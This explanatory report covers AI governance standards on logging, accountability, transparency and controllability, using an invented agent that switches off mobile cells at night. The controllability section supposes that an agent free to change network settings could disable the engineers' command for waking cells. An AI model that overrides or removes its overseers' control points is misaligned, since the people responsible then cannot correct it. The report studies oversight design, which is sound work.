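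The European draft standard for Article 12 is prEN 18229-1, the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. CEN explains that traceability under Article 12 means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. They must be able to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. ISO 7498-2 has a different aim. A log could show that the approved version of the agent ran all night within its limits without showing which engineer overruled it at 02:14.

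Some details of the draft would suit the mobile company. CEN count an expected change that does *not* happen as an event, so the log can show that a cell failed to come back on at five o'clock. The provider must also match the level of traceability to the possible harm. Where the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A death after a blocked ambulance call is irreversible, and the family may not discover the cause for months. The Act as adopted in 2024 generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

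The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, gives more engineering detail. VDE lists three triggers for logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, which includes interventions by users or operators. Entries also include user identities where privacy permits, so this standard could fill the gap about the engineer. However, it provides a sample data structure rather than a fixed format, so a regulator may find it hard to compare the logs of two companies that both conform.

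*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO and CEN have had an agreement since 1991 to avoid duplicate work. Of the two drafts here, the international one supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act.

Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 gives a provider a presumption of conformity yet. National bodies voted on ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the title page of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), and by early June it had reached the final draft stage. On 28 May 2026, CEN submitted prEN 18229-1 for enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development.

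CEN plans to publish the European logging standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply. Providers could get it sooner under an exceptional measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which lets a draft skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. The committee would then deal with the comments in the next version, so known faults could stay in the standard until then.

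### Who can hold AI companies to account

A company with a good log still needs a forum to answer to. The mobile company already has one in the national regulator. The companies that develop the most capable AI models have had less outside scrutiny, but several agreed to more in autumn 2026.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI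 can redact confidential information and request delays.

In Bovens's terms, these arrangements are strong on the account. Assessors inside a company can examine evidence themselves instead of waiting for a report, and they can ask questions and reach a judgement. In November 2026, for example, METR concluded that the August risk report from its host, Anthropic, had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating.

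The consequences are much weaker. A bank examiner works for a supervisor with legal powers over the bank, while METR assesses Anthropic by agreement and cannot fine it or order it to change anything. Bovens also counts informal consequences, such as reputational damage, but these depend on what the assessors can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, and a company can more easily dismiss criticism when nobody else can see the evidence.

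The European Commission has formal powers, including the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that enforcement of most of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, and that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

A forum also needs someone inside the company who can answer. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how the code, which covers general-purpose models, requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Nobody had allocated responsibility in this way in the valley. Doing so makes it harder for departments to blame one another, although it gives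 outsiders no new right to ask questions.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The underlying commitments are voluntary, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that had a bad audit or hired no auditor. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts on time will spend the first month either choosing the criteria or accepting the company's own.

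## Transparency: what information reaches whom

Regulators can judge a company only on the information they have, much of which comes from the company. The AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines transparency for organisations and for systems, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces both definitions in its matrix. An organisation is transparent if it communicates appropriate activities and decisions to relevant stakeholders in a comprehensive, accessible and understandable manner. A system is transparent if appropriate information about it "is made available to relevant stakeholders".

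Organisational transparency covers the mobile company's decision to let an agent switch off cells at night, while system transparency covers the agent's error rate in thinly populated areas. Even if the company published the minutes of every meeting about the agent, it could not tell anyone that error rate, because the software firm has never disclosed it.

### Available or communicated

The definition for systems is less demanding than the one for organisations because it requires only that information be made available, not that it be communicated. The software firm makes information available by uploading a manual to its customer portal, even if nobody opens it, but communicates the information only if somebody receives it.

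Later documents use the stronger verb. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the draft second edition of the AI quality model, defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about the AI system "is communicated to relevant stakeholders". ISO/IEC (2025) made the same change in TS 6254, a specification on explainability, and recorded it in a source note. The 2022 draft of the quality model, by contrast, cites ISO/IEC 22989 and mentions only the change from a property to a degree. It may be based on an earlier version of that vocabulary. The 2022 draft also says the communication should suit the stakeholders' objectives and know-how (ISO/IEC, 2022).

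Suppose page 212 of the manual warns that the forecasts are unreliable where fewer than fifty phones are in range. A tester can confirm that the warning is available by finding the page, but to check whether it has been communicated, the tester has to ask the night-shift engineers which cells need extra care. If three of the twelve engineers know about the warning, the firm has made it available to all of them but communicated it to a quarter.

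### Who decides what is appropriate

ISO/IEC 22989 defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive themselves to be affected by it. The residents of the valley qualify. But the definition of transparency covers only "relevant" stakeholders and includes no criteria for deciding who is relevant.

"Appropriate" is just as open to interpretation. A note in the vocabulary lists examples of appropriate information, including a system's features, performance, limitations, design choices, data sources and labelling protocols. The corresponding note in CEN's draft omits performance, limitations, data sources and labelling protocols. Both lists are only examples, but a firm that used the shorter one as a checklist could leave out the warning about small villages.

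In practice, the organisation that holds the information often decides what to disclose. CEN and CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), a standard that classifies information about AI systems, allows an organisation to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each item and set a level of transparency appropriate to its case. Organisations have good reasons to withhold some information, such as proprietary code or the pay of individual data labellers. But a disclosure might also embarrass the organisation that decides whether to make it. A law, a contract or a regulator can take that decision away from the organisation.

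*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues) compared seven documents, including ISO/IEC 22989 and the AI Act, and found that no two had fully compatible concepts of transparency. All seven tied transparency to particular target groups, but often left those groups unclear. All except ISO/IEC 22989 explicitly mentioned people who are affected by a system but do not use it. Only the AI Act and a German specification, VDE SPEC 90012, specifically addressed regulators. The comparison was a pilot study that relied on the researchers' interpretation of the texts, and it did not include ISO/IEC 12792.

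### Explainability, interpretability and predictability

People often use "transparency" for several neighbouring properties. Each of them answers a different question about the cell-switching agent:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Transparency | What has the software firm told the mobile company about where the forecasts fail? |
| Explainability | Why did the agent switch off the valley's cell at 02:14? |
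| Interpretability | How does the forecasting model turn traffic figures into a decision? |
| Predictability | Will the agent switch off the same cell on New Year's Eve? |

ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. According to a note to this definition, explainability concerns why the system produced a result, not whether the result was the best one. Predictability is the property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about the output.

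The definition of interpretability is less settled. The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 testing report in the matrix defines it as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. ISO/IEC TS 6254 uses "explainability" as an umbrella term that includes interpretability but excludes transparency. In NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, explainability concerns *how* a system made a decision, while interpretability concerns *why* it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. A contract that requires an "explainable" agent should therefore specify the question that the explanation has to answer.

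A system can have one of these properties without another. The software firm could give the engineer the whole forecasting model, with its millions of parameters, and the engineer would still not know why the cell switched off. TS 6254 states in a note that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. A fixed rule that one cell per village stays on would make the agent more predictable without explaining any of its forecasts.

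An explanation can also be sound without giving the real reason. TS 6254 distinguishes a *rationale*, which identifies what actually affected the decision, from a *justification*, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision but may not have affected it. Suppose the agent switched off the cell because a failed sensor reported no traffic. "Only two phones were active in the valley" might justify the same decision, and might be true, but it would not reveal the sensor failure. Either can count as an explanation under TS 6254, but an investigator needs the rationale.

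### The opposite meaning in networking

In networking and distributed systems, a "transparent" component is one that the user doesn't notice. A transparent bridge, for example, joins two networks without the computers on either side needing any information about it. In the AI standards, by contrast, a transparent system is one that people can see inside.

The reference model for open distributed processing, ISO/IEC 10746, makes this usage official. ITU-T publishes the same text for telecommunications as Recommendations X.901 to X.904. The model defines distribution transparency as the property of hiding from a particular user how some parts of a distributed system may behave. It has eight kinds, including these three:

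- Location transparency hides where a component is.
- Relocation transparency hides a component's move from the others that are connected to it.
- Failure transparency hides the failure and recovery of other components.

This kind of hiding is useful because programmers can write software for a network of a thousand machines almost as if it were one machine, and a caller on a moving train doesn't have to choose a new cell every few minutes.

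AI specialists and network engineers who write a specification together may understand "transparent" differently. Suppose the specification says, "Cell switching shall be transparent to subscribers." The network engineer will make sure that phones move to a neighbouring cell without dropping a call, and will consider the test passed if subscribers notice nothing. The AI specialist will expect the company to tell subscribers that an AI system switches cells off at night and which areas this affects, and will consider the test failed if they don't know about it. Both could sign the specification and discover the disagreement only at the acceptance test.

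A requirement for "failure transparency" is riskier still. To a network engineer, it means that when a cell fails to wake up, a neighbouring cell takes over and nobody notices the fault. An AI auditor could read the same phrase as a duty to report failures. If the network hides the fault from the night-shift engineer as well as from callers, the engineer may not learn that the valley depends on its last working cell until that cell stops working too.

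The two requirements are compatible if each specifies what to hide from whom, or what to disclose to whom, instead of just using the word "transparent". The first can state that switching off a cell must not interrupt a call in progress. The second can state that the company must publish the affected areas and alert the engineer to every cell that fails to switch back on.

### How ISO/IEC 12792 organises information

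ISO/IEC 12792 came out in November 2025, and CEN adopted it unchanged as a European Standard in the same month. It sorts information about an AI system into four levels:

| Level | Information it covers | Example for the cell-switching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Effects on society, workers, consumers and the environment | Electricity saved, and areas that may lose coverage |
| System | Intended purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, logging, performance | A warning not to use the agent where a village has only one cell |
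| Model | Algorithm, method of building the model, reliance on other models, correctness | How the model calculates the traffic forecast |
| Dataset | Origin, properties, biases, preparation and maintenance of data | Whether the training data include rural cells |

The levels are modular, which suits an agent that gets its forecasts from another firm. The cell-switching firm can refer to the forecasting firm's documentation for the model and write its own for the whole system. CEN and CENELEC allow the cell-switching firm to leave out the supplier's list of recommended and precluded uses if it considers that list irrelevant to its own system. This keeps the documents short, but the mobile company can miss a warning it should receive, such as advice from the forecasting firm against using its model in mountain valleys.

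The standard is a taxonomy, so it provides common names for pieces of information without obliging anyone to disclose all of them. A buyer could make items mandatory by listing them in a contract. The standard's status as a European Standard does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because only a citation in the Official Journal can do that.

### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately (RGPD, *Article 13*). It also requires them to supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear, as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers.

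"Correct" is an important addition because none of the ISO/IEC definitions of transparency expressly requires the information to be true. "Comprehensible to deployers" also settles who must be able to understand the information. "Concise" and "complete" will sometimes conflict, and the provider has to balance them.

The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* notes that explainability techniques can supply some of this content. The instructions also need information from other sources, because an explanation of one switch-off doesn't show the mobile company how often the agent is wrong.

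The information required by Article 13 goes to the deployer, which here would be the mobile company, not to the people in the valley. Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one, and deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain other uses, as the European Commission explains. A caller without a signal isn't interacting with the agent, so the provider's duty wouldn't cover them. Article 86 gives some affected people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but it exempts the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III. Even if the agent counted as high-risk infrastructure, the resident who could not reach an ambulance would have no right to an explanation under that article.

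Article 13 follows the postponed timetable for high-risk systems, which begins on 2 December 2027, according to *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Even if the agent is not classed as high-risk, the mobile company could copy the article's wording into its contract with the software firm.

### The draft standard for transparency

The draft prEN 18229-2 should turn the general wording of Article 13 into requirements that a provider can check. According to CEN, it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems in any sector. The requirements are the main addition to ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies information but leaves others to decide what to disclose. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

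Readers need the draft's title as well as its number to identify it, because CEN had earlier planned to use prEN 18229-2 for a standard on accuracy and robustness. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, shows that Part 3 still covered both transparency and human oversight in March 2026. When DIN (2026) put Part 3 out for public comment in August, the draft covered only human oversight.

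The transparency draft does not yet give providers a presumption of conformity. The European Commission will not assess whether to cite it until it is a finished standard, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Providers who want detailed requirements sooner can consult DIN's *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems*, a free 78-page specification published in August 2026. It has no special standing under the AI Act.

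### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the transparency of companies that develop foundation models, the large general models on which chatbots and many other products depend. Wan, Klyman and colleagues published the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in December 2025.

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. They cover the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself (including its capabilities and risks), and what happens after release (such as how people use it and with what effects). A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough about its flagship model.

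| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | roughly 40 |

IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored from 46 down to 31. Without IBM, the average would have been about 36. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release.

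The fall from 58 to 40 reflects changes in the index as well as in company behaviour. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators, on data acquisition and monitoring among other subjects, and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Tracking a single company avoids the effect of the added companies, but not of the new indicators. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and at least part of that decline looks real because the company had published no technical report for its Llama 4 models. The index itself contributed to the earlier rise, because in 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and some disclosed information they had never published before.

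The index measures disclosure. A company can earn a point for a clear statement about its training data without letting anyone inspect the data, so a false statement could score as well as a true one. The researchers also did not test whether customers, regulators or the public understood the documents. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the index comes closer to measuring whether information is available than whether anyone has received it.

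The index also doesn't measure good conduct. Under the rules of the first edition, a company could earn the point for disclosing its efforts to reduce a model's risks by reporting that it made none. This is reasonable for a transparency index, because the admission is useful to a buyer, but it means that a high score doesn't show that a model is safe. And since every indicator counts equally, omitting a fact about harm to users lowers the score no more than omitting a fact about hardware.

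### From transparency to accountability

Standards often present transparency as a route to accountability. In the 2022 draft of the quality model, ISO/IEC state that transparency ultimately contributes to trust, accountability and communication among stakeholders. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, follow NIST in calling it a precondition for accountability. This claim is more modest, because it allows for a system to be transparent without being accountable.

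For transparency to *produce* accountability, in the sense of answering for one's actions, four things would have to be true:

1. The company discloses true information about the conduct that matters.
2. The information reaches a forum, such as a regulator or court, that can understand it.
3. The forum can question the company, judge its conduct and impose consequences.
4. The prospect of those consequences leads the company to correct its failures.

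Selective disclosure undermines the argument at the start. Suppose the mobile company serves 1,000 villages for five hours a night each, and the village in one valley loses coverage for four of those hours. The company can truthfully report that coverage was available for 4,996 of 5,000 village-hours, or 99.92%. This figure hides the outage, which is the only fact the regulator needed. Requiring the company to report coverage in the worst-served village as well as the average would reveal it.

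Too much information can have the same effect as too little. If the company sends the regulator every forecast for every cell, the forecasts for the valley will be among millions of entries, and the regulator may have two people to read them. Documents can also be too technical for the people with the strongest reason to complain. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord report a concern that model cards, the short standard documents that accompany many AI models, serve practitioners and regulators better than the people the models affect. Certification labels are easier to read, but the public has to rely on the certifier.

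Even a clear and honest disclosure achieves little if no forum can act on it. If the law sets no target for night-time coverage, the company can publish a map of every switched-off cell and keep switching them off. The residents can read the map, but they can't change provider if no other network covers the valley. In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox observes that transparency often relies on shame, which has little effect on the shameless. The results of the 2025 index fit this. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that the large developers in the middle of the ranking want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to lead.

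As defenders of transparency can point out, disclosure sometimes helps to create a forum. For example, a journalist finds the valley on the map, the residents organise, and parliament gives the regulator a coverage target. But this requires a journalist, organised residents and a willing parliament, which the map does not provide.

Despite these objections, transparency is still a precondition for accountability, provided that it means transparency towards the forum. The public need not see everything. A regulator could obtain the agent's forecasts in confidence, find the faulty sensor and order the company to keep one cell on in every valley. The company would then have answered for the failure, even if the residents never saw the forecasts.

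## Controllability: whether an outside agent can change what the system does

A regulator can order the mobile company to keep one cell on in every valley, but the order is useless unless somebody can change what the agent does. The AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, calls this property controllability. It "allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning", as quoted in the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 matrix. ISO/IEC TS 5723 reuses the definition and notes that a controllable system is "heteronomous", meaning governed by something outside itself.

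### What the definition leaves open

Controllability in this sense is a yes-or-no property. The definition doesn't specify how quickly an outsider must be able to change the system's functioning, or how much of it. The agent is therefore controllable whether the night-shift engineer has a button that wakes every cell or has to email the software firm, which changes a setting three days later.

The outside agent can be a program instead of a person. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification better known as TS 8200, divides a controllable AI system into a part that does the AI work and a part that makes it controllable, and counts the second part as the external agent. A small program that wakes a cell whenever a village loses coverage would therefore be enough to make the system controllable, even if the software firm sold it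 in the same package as the AI and no person could stop either program. It might react faster than an engineer, but a buyer who wants a *person* to be able to intervene has to ask for that separately.

The vocabulary doesn't require the outsider to have permission. A hacker who switches cells on and off also intervenes in the agent's functioning, so under its definition poor security could make the agent controllable. ISO/IEC TS 8200 addresses this by defining a "controller" as an authorised human or other external agent.

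User controllability, from the AI quality model ISO/IEC 25059, is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time. It is narrower and more demanding than controllability. The agent with the button would score well and the agent with the three-day email very badly, although both are controllable. The quality model gives no figure for "in time". Two minutes may be too long when someone needs an ambulance, while a night may be acceptable if the mistake only wastes electricity.

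The draft second edition of ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025) is inconsistent about user controllability. The definition refers to a user and a degree, but a later clause explains it as a property that lets a *controller* intervene in a timely manner. Since a controller can be a program, a system could fit this explanation even if its user could not intervene.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 distinguishes user controllability, which is mainly about the interface, from controllability, which is more about the functions behind it. For example, a large, clearly labelled button that connects to nothing has a good interface but no function. Carmakers use "controllability" differently, to mean whether the people involved can avoid harm after a fault.

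### States and transitions in TS 8200

TS 8200 sets two conditions for controllability. The system must represent its state to the controller so that the controller can act on it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

A *state* is a stage of the system's operation. A radio cell's power and temperature vary continuously, but an engineer needs a few named states, such as "on", "asleep" and "waking". ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful for the system's purpose and last long enough for people to test it. Qualified people should be able to observe it, and a defined set of operations should lead to it.

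A state can be safe or unsafe regardless of whether the system is working as specified. If the agent switches off the valley's only cell because it forecasts no traffic, it is working as specified, but the state is unsafe. A crash at midnight that leaves every cell on is a failure, but the state is safe. ISO/IEC treat an AI system wrongly blocking a loan as a failure but not an unsafe state. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of a safe state as one without unwanted consequences, since the applicant presumably wanted the loan. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so if the console can't distinguish a sleeping cell from a broken one, the engineer should treat the state as unsafe.

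The controller can observe the state by requesting values from the system, receiving signals it sends, or watching what it physically does. These observations can disagree. For example, a cell with a broken antenna might report that it is on while a technician with a phone in the valley gets no signal.

A *transition* takes the system from one state to another. Its target is a finite set of states that the stakeholders accept. The trigger can be a controller's command, a condition that the system detects itself, or an outside event such as a power cut. Designers must distinguish a sufficient condition, which causes the transition by itself, from a necessary one, which must hold but may not be enough. If a cell needs both the engineer's command and mains power to wake, the command is necessary but not sufficient. An engineer who thinks the command is sufficient may not check that the cell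 has woken.

ISO/IEC acknowledge that nobody can determine all of a deep learning model's outputs in advance, so there may always be states that the designers haven't identified. The company therefore can't specify every state from which the engineer may have to move the system, even though it can specify exactly which states the engineer should be able to move it to.

A transition can have two phases. During *launching*, the system starts the internal operations it needs. During *adaptation*, the surroundings react to the change and the system adjusts until it is stable. If the transition fails, the system can return to its original state and either stay there or try again. The transition may also have *side effects* on the surroundings, some of them irreversible. For example, waking a cell restores coverage but doesn't connect the calls people attempted while it was asleep.

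### One complete transfer of control

A *control point* is a part of the interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a function. The control points for a particular purpose form a *span of control*. A controller takes over these points in an *engagement* and releases them in a *disengagement*, which together make up a *control transfer*.

In the following invented example, the system is the agent together with the cells that it switches:

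| Time | Event | Term in TS 8200 |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | The agent switches off the valley's only cell | Transition to an unsafe state |
| 02:20 | The engineer sees on the console that the cell is asleep and no other cell covers the village | Observation |
| 02:21 | The engineer selects the cell's wake command and its night schedule | Span of control |
| 02:22 | The agent releases both, and the console confirms that the engineer has them | Disengagement and engagement |
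| 02:23 | The engineer sends the wake command | Control |
| 02:23–02:27 | The cell's computer and transmitter start up | Launching |
| 02:27–02:29 | Phones reconnect and nearby cells adjust their power | Adaptation |
| 02:29 | The cell provides stable coverage | Target state |
| 04:00 | The engineer returns both control points to the agent | Transfer back |

When a resident calls an ambulance at 02:40, the call goes through.

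The transfer at 02:22 doesn't wake the cell. ISO/IEC note that a control transfer only hands over the control points, which the new controller must then use. If another alarm distracts the engineer at that moment, the valley stays without coverage, and the agent can no longer wake the cell even if it detects new traffic.

The *cost of control* includes resources such as time and energy, and effects on the surroundings. ISO/IEC treat the cost of transferring control separately. This intervention occupies the engineer for nine minutes, from observation to stable coverage. If the agent made forty such mistakes between midnight and 5 a.m., handling them one at a time would take six hours, an hour longer than the period itself. A system can therefore be controllable in each case and still make more mistakes than its controller can handle.

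During a transfer of control, the engineer may not know whether the cell is asleep or broken. The agent may also have sent another switch-off command at 02:21 that reaches the cell after the engineer has woken it. The designers could prevent such late commands by having the agent cancel any outstanding ones before the console confirms the transfer.

Handing control back to the agent is also risky. If the agent regains control of the cell at 04:00 with the same failed traffic sensor, it will forecast an empty valley again and may switch the cell off at 04:01. When returning the control points, the engineer therefore has to pass on the reason for the intervention or a rule that the cell must stay on.

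### The stricter meaning in control theory

Control engineers had a mathematical definition of controllability long before there were AI standards. Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman called a system controllable if suitable inputs can drive it from any state to any other in a finite time. The simplest case is a linear system that changes in steps:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that describes the state at step k, and u(k) is the input. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input affects it. A system with n state variables is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, which means that n of its columns are independent:

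[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

Suppose that two cells, one in the valley and one in the town, normally transmit at 20 watts. The state variables x₁ and x₂ are the number of watts by which the valley's cell and the town's cell are above or below normal. The engineer has one dial, which adds the same number of watts to both, and each cell keeps its power until the next command. With semicolons between the rows of each matrix:

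A = [1 0; 0 1], B = [1; 1], AB = [1; 1]

[B, AB] = [1 1; 1 1]

The determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the rank is 1 instead of 2, and the system is not controllable in Kalman's sense. The engineer can raise or lower both cells together but cannot change the difference between them. For example, the engineer cannot give the valley ten extra watts without also giving the town ten more.

The same system meets the ISO/IEC definition because the dial is a control point, the engineer is an authorised human, and turning the dial changes what the cells do. That definition requires only that an outsider can intervene, while Kalman's requires that interventions can move the system into any state.

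Now suppose that the valley's cell drifts halfway back to its normal power every minute:

A = [0.5 0; 0 1], AB = [0.5; 1]

[B, AB] = [1 0.5; 1 1]

The determinant is now 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. To give only the valley 10 extra watts, the engineer first turns both cells down by 20 watts. A minute later, the valley's cell has recovered to 10 watts below normal, while the town's is still 20 below. The engineer then turns both up by 20 watts, which leaves the valley 10 watts above normal and the town at normal power.

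The method works, but for a minute both cells transmit at zero watts and neither can carry an emergency call. Kalman's condition doesn't cover what happens on the way to the target or limit the inputs. To give the valley 15 extra watts in two steps, the engineer would first have to lower the power of both cells by 30 watts, which is impossible for a cell that starts at 20.

Kalman's requirement is also stricter than safety requires. The engineer only needs to be able to reach a safe combination of power levels from whatever state the system is in, not every combination. The target states in TS 8200 are closer to this need, although they have no simple mathematical test.

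Kalman's companion notion is observability, which means that someone can work out the state from the system's outputs over time. Suppose the console shows only how far the two cells' total power is above or below normal. This output is Cx, with C = [1 1]. A two-state system is observable if C and CA together have rank 2. When both cells keep their power, CA is also [1 1], so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable. A reading of zero could mean that both cells are at 20 watts, or that the valley's cell is off and the town's is at 40.

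When the valley's cell drifts, CA is [0.5 1] and the rank is 2. If the reading falls from 10 to 5 in a minute without any command, the extra ten watts must have been in the valley, because only that cell drifts.

The first condition in ISO/IEC TS 8200, that the system represents its state to the controller, resembles Kalman's observability. The second, that the system carries out instructions, resembles his controllability. Kalman treated these as separate properties, but ISO/IEC TS 8200 requires both for controllability. A control engineer could therefore call a system controllable even if nobody can see its state, while an AI specialist who follows TS 8200 would not.

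### Why the rank test does not fit a learned model

An engineer can estimate A and B for two cells by turning the dial and recording what happens. The agent's forecasting model has no such pair of matrices because it is nonlinear, so doubling the number of phones need not double its response. A linear approximation based on ordinary nights could fail on New Year's Eve. Control theorists have tests for nonlinear systems, but these require equations for how the system changes and often cover only states near the starting point.

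It is also unclear what counts as the model's state. Its millions of parameters may stay fixed all night while the recent traffic readings change every minute. For an agent that uses a language model, the state would also include the text it has processed so far. A useful target is usually a behaviour, such as never leaving a village without coverage, rather than one set of numbers. If the software firm retrains the model, earlier analysis may no longer apply.

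Even a positive result would show only that some input makes the model keep the cell on, not that the engineer could find that input or send it. Full controllability through the text box would be a serious fault in a chatbot, because anyone who typed the right words could make it produce anything. The mobile company can apply Kalman's test to the simpler parts of its network, but it has to test actual interventions on the learned model.

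### Autonomy and meaningful human control

ISO/IEC TR 24028, the 2020 overview of trustworthiness in AI, defines an autonomous system as one that follows its own rules as a result of self-learning. According to a note that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces, such systems are not subject to external control or oversight. By this definition, no system can be both autonomous and controllable. TS 8200 avoids the conflict by covering "automated" systems, and states that an AI system doesn't control itself.

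The committee's matrix now marks the 2020 definition as deprecated. Under the later definition in ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can change its own goal or domain "without external intervention, control or oversight". This could mean either that the system can change its goal when nobody happens to intervene, even if an engineer could have stopped it, or that nobody is able to intervene.

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe autonomous systems as working independently in particular contexts while people keep authority over them, which is nearly the opposite of the view in the 2020 overview. Their survey concerns "meaningful human control", a term that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in a 2013 report on British weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The term still has no generally accepted definition, and the United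 States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential account of control, drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. As Liu and Xu summarise it, the mechanism behind an action must respond to reasons for and against that action, and the person who acts must own the mechanism, so that someone can be held responsible for the outcome.

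A system can be under meaningful human control without being controllable, and vice versa. An agent that keeps the valley's cell on because residents may need an ambulance, and whose decisions a named manager answers for, plausibly meets both conditions for meaningful human control. If it has no stop button, however, it is not controllable. Another agent might have an excellent stop button but fail the first condition because it ignores the residents' needs whenever nobody presses the button.

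Liu and Xu recommend giving AI systems less authority as the risk increases. An AI system could handle routine tasks alone, make proposals under human supervision where the risk is moderate, and only support human decisions where it is high. The cell-switching agent makes decisions at more than one of these risk levels. Switching off one of ten overlapping cells in a city centre is low-risk, while switching off the only cell in a valley is high-risk. The company could let the agent decide alone in the city and require an engineer's approval in the valley.

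An agent can be highly autonomous in its task and still controllable. It might switch 300 cells a minute without approval, while the engineer can still halt it. The engineer couldn't assess 300 decisions a minute, so they would have to control the agent through general limits, such as a rule that one cell per village stays on. Liu and Xu see the speed of autonomous systems and the difficulty of understanding their decisions as the main challenge to direct supervision.

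This compatibility ends when the agent can change its own control points. If it may change any network setting to save electricity, it could disable the command engineers use to wake cells, because waking cells uses electricity. The engineers would therefore have control only as long as the agent left that command alone. To keep the agent controllable, the company has to prevent it from changing those control points, however much freedom it has elsewhere.

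People may also fail to use the control they have. Liu and Xu mention the concern that people rely too much on machines that outperform human experience. For example, after 200 nights without a fault, an engineer may assume that there is a good reason for an odd-looking switch-off. Their paper reviews concepts and literature, so it explains what meaningful control would require rather than how often people achieve it.

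### Controllable by whom

None of these definitions of controllability specifies which outsider should be able to intervene. This became a legal issue in 2026 in a dispute between Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's usage policy for the department's work with Claude prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude could not do such work safely or reliably. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department held that suppliers should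 have no veto over it. In late February and early March 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

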